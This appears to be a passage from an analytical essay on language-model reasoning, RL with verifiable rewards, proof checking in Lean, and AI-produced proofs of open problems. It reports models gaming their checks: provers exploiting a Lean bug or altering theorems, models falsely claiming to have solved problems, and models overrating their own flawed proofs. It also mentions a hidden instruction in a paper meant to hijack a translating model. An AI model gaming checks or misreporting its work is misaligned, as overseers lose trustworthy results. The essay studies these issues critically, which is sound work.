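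Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to confusion about the task, since the models often check whether a statement is true instead of answering whether the user believes it. When the user believed a false statement, the model answered correctly 25% of the time if its chain of thought checked the facts and 76% of the time if it didn't. A single instruction not to check the facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, averaged over four common ways of stating a belief. An instruction to check them lowered accuracy from 48% to 37%.

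These results are strong evidence against the claim that such models can't distinguish belief from fact. But even with the instruction, the models got about one in five of these very easy questions wrong. The study didn't test the leading commercial models. It also didn't test people, who might be puzzled by the question too, because someone who has just stated a belief and asks "Do I believe that?" may seem to be asking whether they are right.

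The failure is also the opposite of sycophancy, in which a model accepts too much from the user, as when it "proves" a false theorem. A model that answers "no" here overrides what the user has just said with its own view of the facts. Training models to correct users' errors could therefore make them worse at recording what users believe, unless the training also covers that task.

### Overstating and taking back

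A speaker who claims more than the evidence supports takes on a commitment without being entitled to it. Bakhshi tried to measure this in argumentative essays in *Saying More Than They Know* (2026). He compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). His main score rises when a text uses many rhetorical devices, such as lists of three, but few expressions that limit a claim or point to its evidence, such as "may" or "some studies suggest".

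The models' essays scored significantly higher than those of either human group. They also contained about twice as many phrases that sound hesitant without limiting any particular claim. This is one of the few comparisons with people, and it is useful for understanding style, but it is weak evidence about whether the models are entitled to their claims, because the score depends on wording and not on whether the evidence exists. An essay that attributed a cautious claim to an invented study would score well. A proof justifies stating its conclusion without hedging, but it could score badly if it were written rhetorically.

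Researchers have done much less systematic study of models' withdrawals of claims. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It recommended regulation instead, partly because these products can give "genuine comfort". He then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that the products increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health, and asked whether this conflicted with its earlier answer. Claude replied that it did, and that a ban would become easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never wrote that its earlier claim was false, and Muhammad bases his verdict on its withdrawals largely on that omission.

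Claude may have had nothing to retract. Alcohol can comfort people and still damage their health, so the hypothetical studies didn't contradict the claim about comfort. They did weaken the case against a ban, and Claude adjusted that part of its answer. Its conditional wording was also reasonable, since Muhammad had presented the studies as hypothetical. He acknowledges the objection that people also often forget what they said or obscure a change of mind by talking about nuance, but he didn't put the same questions to anyone else.

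## Training on correct answers and valid proofs

Some of the failures in those tests may reflect what developers have rewarded. For example, raters who prefer agreeable answers can teach a model to give in when challenged. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead use verifiable rewards, which depend on an automatic check. The training claim is about next-token prediction, so it doesn't cover this kind of training.

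### How the reward changes the weights

Developers give the model a problem and have it write several answers. A program checks each answer and awards 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful answers more probable and the others less so, and the process repeats with new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

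J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, x is a problem, y is an answer the model writes to it, and r is the reward. E is the average over problems and answers, so J is simply the share of answers that pass.

A widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each answer with the others in its group. Answer i gets the "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

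Suppose a model makes eight attempts to prove that √8 is irrational. Six contain the faulty step "hence 8 divides p", and two correctly infer that 4 divides p. If a checker that examines every line gives valid proofs a reward of 1 and faulty ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each valid proof has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each faulty one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

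| What the checker reads | Rewards | Advantage of the two valid proofs | Advantage of the six faulty proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line | 1 for valid, 0 for faulty | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Only the verdict, "√8 is irrational" | 1 for all eight | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each answer in proportion to that answer's advantage, with limits to keep any single update from being too large. If the checker scores only the verdict, all eight attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. In the basic version, every token in an answer has the same advantage, so training reinforces even the useless steps in a successful attempt. This may be one reason models write steps that their answers don't depend on.

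If the same eight proofs were training text, cross-entropy loss would be lowest for a model that wrote the faulty step 75% of the time. But with a reward for valid proofs, a model that writes a valid proof with probability q has J = q, which is highest when q is 1, no matter what most people write. Likewise, a reward for the truth about the Great Wall would favour the answer that only 30% of texts give.

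But the model has to produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it. If it gets a problem right 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, every attempt fails and every advantage is zero. If the model succeeded only once in a million attempts, training would almost never have anything to reinforce.

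### What each check lets through

Developers use three main kinds of check on mathematical work, and each can reward something it shouldn't.

| What earns the reward | What the check examines | What can earn it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A correct final answer | Whether the answer matches a known one | A lucky guess, or faulty reasoning that ends in the right place |
| A formal proof that Lean accepts | Whether each step follows by fixed rules | A proof of a mistranslated statement, or a trick that exploits a software bug |
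| An informal proof that another model approves | Whether the grader finds a fault | A convincing proof with an error that the grader misses |

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that models rarely solved. Models trained on final answers had solved 31 of these problems at least once. For four of the 31, none of the correct answers came with valid reasoning.

By early 2025, models trained on final answers did very well in competitions that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and experts with olympiad experience graded the attempts. Most models scored below 5%. The best, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, scored 30%.

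The models often called a crucial step "trivial" or assumed that a pattern in small cases always held. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. Alibaba's QwQ found that all even numbers satisfied one problem's condition, then boxed only 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a final answer in a box. They didn't compare different kinds of training, so they can't show that final-answer rewards caused the poor proofs, and olympiad problems are also harder. But the results show that a model could be excellent at finding answers and still bad at proving things.

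When a proof assistant checks every step, training doesn't reward a right answer reached by an invalid argument. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns this way. Its network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in the proof assistant Lean. A language model then translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. It searched through possible steps, Lean checked the results, and training used only the successful proofs and disproofs.

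On a test of 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. The errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite claim that AlphaProof can prove or disprove. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. If the translation doesn't allow for this, the true statement a − b + b = a can become one that fails for a = 2 and b = 3, which AlphaProof could correctly disprove. Mistranslation matters if people take a proof of the Lean statement as an answer to the original question, so experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand for AlphaProof. It solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of computation on each. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

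AlphaProof's network learns which step to write next by minimising cross-entropy, the same loss as in pretraining. About 90% of the examples at this stage are proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof found and Lean accepted, and the rest are human-written. Whether training on next-token prediction favours valid inferences therefore depends on where the tokens came from.

Lean can't directly check a proof written in prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the grader's.

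Under this reward, a grader that correctly gave the √8 text a 0 would receive full reward even if it objected to the harmless assumption that p and q have no common factor. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the grader's criticisms and used these scores to train a "meta-verifier", a model that checks whether the faults a grader reports are real and justify its score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the meta-verifier also measured that quality.

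The grader then supplied rewards for a model that writes proofs. When this model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well:

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the claimed score) × (quality of the self-criticism).

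The table shows the reward when the response has the required format and the self-criticism gets full marks for quality.

| Grader's score for the proof | Score the writer claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system therefore gets a higher reward for admitting failure than for falsely claiming success. Kalai and colleagues found that most tests lack this incentive. After writing, grading and revising many drafts, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own grader.

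Training depended much more heavily on the grader. The proof writer started from a copy of the grader's weights, so the two may miss the same errors. In the last two rounds, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if the grader consistently missed some kind of error, training could reinforce that error round after round.

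Models have become much better at grading proofs. In the study of the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9. For the 2026 olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* combined the judgements of three models, and human reviewers checked every solution and changed few of the scores. The individual graders were less consistent. Human reviewers and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 47.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave it 66.1%. Gemini also raised its own score from 74.4% to 85.7%. Model graders are now the standard tool for this work despite their known biases, according to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

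GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad, while the best score a year earlier was 30%. This is strong evidence that the poor proofs of 2025 didn't reflect a permanent limit of language models, but we can't tell from the scores which kind of training produced the improvement.

### New ability or better selection

Researchers disagree about whether rewards teach a model to solve new problems or only make it more likely to produce solutions it could already write. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The two invented problems in the table show how training could raise a model's average accuracy and still reduce the number of problems it can solve.

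| | Chance of solving A in one attempt | Chance of solving B in one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In experiments with models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. The base models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind makes correct solutions easier to sample but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They found that models could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions, and suggest that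 larger-scale reinforcement learning might also add some.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. A curriculum usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. This could work because training needs occasional successes to reinforce. If practice on easier problems raised the chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in fifty, about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

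AlphaProof provides evidence that large-scale training can add ability. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with little search, while early versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more. For the hardest problems, the system also trained on many variants it generated, such as simpler or more general versions. This raised its success rate on the set from 43.7% to 58.3%, though with about a thousand times as much computation per problem. Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof on tens of millions of problems, whereas the main mathematical models in Yue and colleagues' study learned from much smaller sets, so both findings could be correct.

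Neither finding supports the strong form of the performance claim, that models can't reason reliably because of how they are trained. If Yue and colleagues are right, base models could already write valid solutions to some hard competition problems. If later training adds ability, a description of pretraining leaves out part of what the finished model learned. Even if rewards add no new ability and only make valid proofs more likely, an increase from 5% to 90% would matter a great deal to anyone who needs a proof and can't check 20 attempts to find a valid one.

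### Whether the reward supplies a norm

Rewarding correct answers seems to bring a norm into training, because it favours the right answer even when most texts give a wrong one. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe verifiable rewards as a strong and objective signal. They think the term "stochastic parrot" suited earlier models but not reasoning models, which have learned to reason as a behaviour by imitating successful reasoners and refining the result. They don't claim that this makes a model answerable for its conclusions, but someone could add that a system trained to meet a standard of correctness is subject to that standard.

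Defenders of the standing claim can reply that the people who wrote the check set the standard, not the model. On this view, training has changed which answers the model usually gives, and this is just one more regularity in its output. On the related question of reliability, Kambhampati argues in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* that language models can't guarantee that their answers are correct. He favours pairing them with outside tools, as AlphaProof does with Lean.

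But the reply leaves out a difference between the model and the driver whose engine happens to stall at red lights. The engine conforms to the law by coincidence, whereas a model trained on correct answers tends to be right because training selected for being right. We say that a heart has malfunctioned if it stops pumping, because pumping is what hearts are for. In the same sense, a wrong answer from such a model is a failure and not merely unusual. This weakens the charge of bullshit, which depends on what training selects for. It doesn't establish commitment, because something can have a function, as a heart does, without being expected to defend or withdraw claims.

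Training selects for proofs that pass the check, which aren't always correct. Suppose 60% of a model's proofs are valid and only those pass. Training would favour a change to 30% valid proofs and 50% faulty ones that the checker accepts, because 80% would then pass.

Something like this may have happened with Lean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) discuss a bug in older versions of Lean that let the "apply?" command report success without producing a theorem that Lean's core checker had verified. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs can't support such a general claim, and they don't show whether training had rewarded using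 the bug or the model found it by chance.

Other developers treat such exploits as a practical problem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes an extra check that a finished proof proves the theorem the model was given, because the model might otherwise alter the theorem. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, found in 2026 that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), AI systems also helped find several bugs in Lean itself that could have let it accept invalid proofs, and Lean's developers fixed them in 2026.

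A mathematical theorem gives a reason to expect loopholes. Joar Skalse and co-authors published it in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it. A check is exploitable if some change in behaviour raises the score on the check while lowering real success. If a system can make every small adjustment to some way of behaving, then every check is exploitable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as real success does or scores them all equally. If the system can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, some imperfect checks are not exploitable. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

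A system that exploits a check may still be subject to a norm. Students who cheat in an exam break a rule that applies to them, and they may know it. But calling a model's attempt cheating assumes a standard beyond the automatic score, and the reward doesn't include that standard when the check is wrong. In these cases people applied the standard when they noticed the false success, rejected it and repaired the check.

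### Fields without a checker

In law, history and much of medicine, no program can tell whether an argument is good. Researchers could test directly whether habits learned from checked mathematics carry over to such fields by training two copies of a model, only one of them on verifiable rewards, and having experts compare their arguments without knowing which copy wrote which.

The indirect evidence suggests such habits don't carry over automatically, even within mathematics. Models of early 2025 could find answers but not prove olympiad theorems. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that Gemini 3 Pro proved 56% of a standard set of problems in Lean, compared with 88% for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialised model. Technical issues may have lowered Gemini's score, however. DeepSeek's proof-writing model needed a separate reward before it assessed its own work honestly. GPT-5.4 was almost as good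 as GPT-5.5 at proving true theorems but much worse at refusing to prove false ones.

Some general methods could still be useful outside mathematics. A model that has learned to look for counterexamples might find an obviously valid contract that a proposed legal rule would make void, much as p = 4 shows that 8 can divide p² without dividing p. It would still need information about which precedents bind the court, which practice with irrational numbers wouldn't provide.

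Developers could also train graders for these fields, as Shao and colleagues did for prose proofs. Their method needs experts whose scores reliably reflect correctness. Historians can usually agree that a citation is invented, but they may disagree about which interpretation of a war is best, and a grader trained on their scores would learn to reward whatever those historians find persuasive. Communications of the ACM warns that people who train models may inadvertently reward responses in ways that don't promote truthfulness. When experts have no independent way to settle who is right, a model grader would repeat this problem on a larger scale.

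## Proofs by language models and who vouches for them

Mathematicians have an independent way to settle whether a proof is right, but somebody has to apply it. During 2025 and 2026, language models moved from competition problems to some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Official competition graders checked some of their proofs, while volunteers checked others by running software on code that nobody had read in full.

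### From olympiads to open problems

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The competition's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, whereas OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's. GPT-5.5's score on the 2026 USA olympiad also came from outside the competition. Such tests use problems with known solutions, which makes checking much easier, as Tanswell and Berg point out.

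Open problems have no known solution to compare a proof with. According to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, a "vibe-coded" Lean proof settled one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions in October 2025, meaning that people had a language model write the code. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

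The next major announcement was OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem is whether the equations that describe how fluids flow can "blow up", letting a smooth flow reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. On 8 September, OpenAI published a written proof that the equations can blow up, and a Lean version of it. According to The Week's *Proof*, 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their unpublished ideas, which the company denies.

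The proof solves the problem as the Clay Institute stated it, but not the one most experts had in mind. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official statement lets a solver add an external force to the fluid, and that the model's proof depends on a highly contrived one. Three mathematicians soon proved that the blow-up disappears without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concluded that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem isn't. No proof checker could have detected this mismatch, because the proof is correct for the problem as stated.

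On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Within a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that OpenAI corrected others whose errors had invalidated their conclusions, and that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be right or repairable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

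Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Clay problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page written proof private while five outside physicists assessed the claim. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the right problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

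Ten days later Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a function that encodes the prime numbers equals zero. If it is true, it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge published no written proof, only 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code. The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which made checks by people outside the company even more important.

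### What Lean guarantees

A small program called the kernel checks each step of every Lean proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Other parts of Lean search for steps or fill in routine details, and a bug in those parts does no harm as long as the kernel still checks the result. The "apply?" bug that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on was dangerous because it bypassed the kernel. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel but not the author, whether the author is a professor, a student or a language model.

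noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that the kernel leaves for people to check. The proof's author may have added an axiom, and so assumed something instead of proving it. The author may also have taken a shortcut, such as the placeholder "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. And the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and a text search can find a "sorry", but someone has to read the statement to check its meaning.

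Suppose a student wants to prove in Lean that √8 is irrational and writes this:

`theorem sqrt8 (p q : ℕ) : (p / q)^2 ≠ 8`

The theorem states only that no whole number has a square of 8, which is obvious since 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. It looks like a claim about every fraction p/q, but ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another. So 17/6 is 2, and p/q is always a whole number. Lean would accept a short proof of the theorem without any warning. To say what they meant, the student has to make Lean treat p as a fraction by writing `((p : ℚ) / q)^2 ≠ 8`.

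The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof dealt with each of these risks. Maier reports that by 22 November they had found no added axioms and no "sorry". Lean's own checker had accepted every part of the proof, and so had four other kernels written independently by different programmers. Two of those four come with a formal argument that they can't accept a false proof. Some of the longest runs hadn't finished, but no check had rejected anything.

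The proof uses the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year earlier, when nobody had a proof, so they couldn't have tailored it to this one. Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and people read the definitions by hand. The volunteers also combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This derivation would probably have failed if Mathlib's statement hadn't correctly expressed the hypothesis.

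### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in two forms, one written and one in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean version doesn't confirm the written one. They begin with a much simpler claim, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A correct proof factorises it as (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. They asked the model to write that argument in Lean. It returned code with the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it.

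A user who saw only Lean's result could conclude that the original argument was sound. Similarly, a model asked to translate the faulty proof about √8 might replace "8 divides p" with "4 divides p", and Lean would accept the repaired version while the error remained in the original text. When developers tell a model to revise until Lean accepts the result, the model succeeds if it proves the theorem, whether or not it preserves the argument.

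Bastounis and his co-authors found that an estimate in the written Navier–Stokes proof uses four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. The team doesn't claim that the written proof is wrong, and its leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is secure, but the written proof still needs an ordinary referee.

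Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in all cases. But a program may still succeed on a particular paper, just as programmers can prove that particular programs stop.

### What this does to the performance claim

The Riemann proof is very strong evidence against the claim that language models can't construct proofs because of how they are trained. No proof of the hypothesis existed for Claude to copy. A proof also can't get past the kernel by resembling good mathematics, since the kernel would reject "hence 8 divides p" however natural it sounded. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, so the proof isn't the model's alone. But he credits Claude with the crucial steps, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved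 Riemann Hypothesis*, and acknowledged that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

The results are much weaker evidence that models prove things reliably. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how often the models failed. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which by the company's account number in the thousands. Three manuscripts, 0.4% of the total, were withdrawn on the first day, but that figure includes only the errors people found in a day. More than half of the main results had no Lean proof that might have exposed a mistake.

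It also matters whether "reliable" describes the model alone or the model together with a checker. A model that failed 99 times in 100 could still supply reliable theorems if Lean rejected the failures. Kambhampati recommends combining a model with a checker, and the autumn's results support his advice. The remaining claim is that a written proof from a language model needs checking before anyone relies on it. Mathematicians expect one another's proofs to be checked too, though they often know more about how a human author is likely to go wrong.

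### "Quus" and the limits of finite training

Tanswell and Berg maintain that even a perfect record wouldn't be enough. They want to know whether a proof from a language model can give mathematical justification, which they distinguish from very good evidence, and they begin with Kripke's puzzle about rules. Kripke defined "quus" in this way:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

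If someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, all their past sums fit both addition and quus, so those sums don't show which one the person means. The two give different answers only in a new case such as 68 and 57, where addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Tanswell and Berg move the point where the answers start to differ beyond any sum that people have ever worked out, so no test so far could reveal the difference.

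A language model learns from a finite set of examples, and infinitely many patterns fit any finite set. More training rules out some of them but always leaves others. Even with small numbers, a model might have learned a concept on which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5. Its definitions and rules of inference could deviate in the same way. Tanswell and Berg's argument requires only that the model's next use of a symbol could differ from a mathematician's, not that the model actually follows a deviant rule. They conclude that a long run of correct proofs, like a passed Miller–Rabin primality test, is strong evidence but not mathematical justification.

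People also learn from finitely many examples, so the argument seems to apply equally to human mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg reply that they are not defending a general scepticism. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely acquire deviant concepts and that others can easily correct them when they do. Language models don't share this background with us, and they already "respond strangely and arbitrarily" in ways nobody can predict.

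This reply replaces a logical point about every learner with an empirical one about how often models deviate, which researchers can measure and developers can reduce. That is awkward for Tanswell and Berg, who also hold that their argument doesn't depend on models staying unreliable. They could fall back on biology alone, arguing that it gives us a reason to trust people that no test record could give us for a model. But models learn from what people have written, so they have some connection to human mathematical practice.

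The worry still has some experimental support. GPT-4 deciphered likely sentences better than unlikely ones, so testing it only on likely sentences would have overestimated its ability. This is a good reason not to trust a model's unchecked answers on unfamiliar problems.

Readers can, however, check a proof without trusting its author. If a model had learned quus instead of addition, this would matter only when it wrote a false line, and a reader could check and reject that line without knowing what the model had learned. Lean defines addition of natural numbers by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Its kernel applies these rules to every proof, whatever concept the author may have had. Tanswell and Berg accept that a proof's origin wouldn't matter if people could check it in the usual way, so the argument about quus supports their conclusion only if such checking fails.

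### Whether people can check the proofs

Tanswell and Berg think such checking is largely "a mirage" for any proof of considerable complexity. They borrow an idea from the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls a person helped by a machine a "centaur", such as a chess grandmaster who trains with a computer but plays their own games. In a "reverse centaur", the machine makes the decisions and the person watches for mistakes, like a driver supervising a car's autopilot. Doctorow complains that people are bad at staying alert for errors that occur rarely and unpredictably.

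Tanswell and Berg give reasons why checking a model's proof is harder for a mathematician than checking a colleague's. Some studies suggest that mathematicians often judge a proof by its main idea and by whether its methods suit the problem, without reading every line, although eye-tracking experiments point the other way. Such checking works because human authors write in good faith and tend to make familiar kinds of mistakes. A model's errors can appear anywhere, including in routine passages that no competent mathematician would get wrong. Its fluent style hides them, because readers usually take fluency as a sign that the author knows the subject. If models improve, their errors become rarer and harder to stay alert for.

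The autumn's events support part of this. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* says that the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof was found only after two weeks of detailed checking. The 722 manuscripts also included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

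The proofs people accept can become more trustworthy as models improve, even if checking gets harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a model's proofs are faulty and a referee catches 80% of those while accepting every valid proof. About 2.2% of the accepted proofs will be faulty. If a better model gets only 1% wrong and a bored referee catches just a tenth of those, the figure falls to 0.9%. The reverse centaur argument does show that the referee contributes less, so readers rely more on the model's record. Someone who only wants true theorems is still better off, but the change matters to Tanswell and Berg because they think a record can't provide mathematical justification.

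Nobody seems to have made the central comparison, which is how often referees catch errors in proofs written by people and in proofs written by models. Researchers could plant the same errors in both kinds of proof, hide which ones came from models, and count how many errors the referees find in each kind.

### Whether formalisation closes the gap

A computer can check a proof without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. Tanswell and Berg consider a process in which a language model translates a written proof into Lean and the kernel then checks the translation. They argue that the model's weaknesses also affect the translation. If Lean rejects the result, the written proof may still be valid, because there are many ways to mistranslate a good proof into a bad one. If Lean accepts it, an accident is less likely, but the model may have changed the theorem into something trivial,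 added an assumption or made the argument circular.

They also worry that an ambitious author could cheat by hiding an instruction in a paper telling the model to ignore everything else and output a proof of some easier result. Somebody would then have to inspect the formal code for tricks, becoming a reverse centaur again and reading something less legible than the original proof.

The study of the Navier–Stokes proof largely supports Tanswell and Berg's view of translated arguments. The Riemann proof avoids the problem of mistranslation because Alpöge released no written argument to translate. Only the statement had to match human mathematics, and it is short and people had written it before the proof existed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers also worked on an inert export of the proof, so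 any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

Error is still possible, since several kernels could share a flaw. But Tanswell and Berg accept in a footnote that the mere possibility of error can't rule out mathematical justification, because then no human proof would provide it either. So they need another reason to say that a theorem checked this way lacks justification. The most promising one is that nobody can follow the proof, which philosophers have debated for almost fifty years.

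### The Four Colour Theorem

According to the Four Colour Theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. They had reduced the problem to 1,482 configurations and used a computer to check them all because doing so by hand was too much work. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem and that probably none ever would. He thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a rational person can grasp and verify it as a whole. In his view, people knew the theorem only as they know the result of an experiment, by trusting that the equipment had worked.

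Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that people did the calculations correctly. Requiring proofs to be surveyable would also exclude the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof no one person can take in. Mathematicians came to accept the computer proof, and Georges Gonthier later formalised it in a proof assistant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, says of such cases that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Anyone who distrusts one computer can use another, or ask for a formal proof.

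Tanswell and Berg compare an unchecked proof from a language model with Appel and Haken's computation, and consider the model less reliable. But the Riemann proof had been checked much more strictly than the Four Colour proof had been in 1977, because people had read its statement and several kernels had agreed that the proof was valid. It would be hard to accept the Four Colour proof as establishing a theorem and reject the Riemann proof because a machine was involved.

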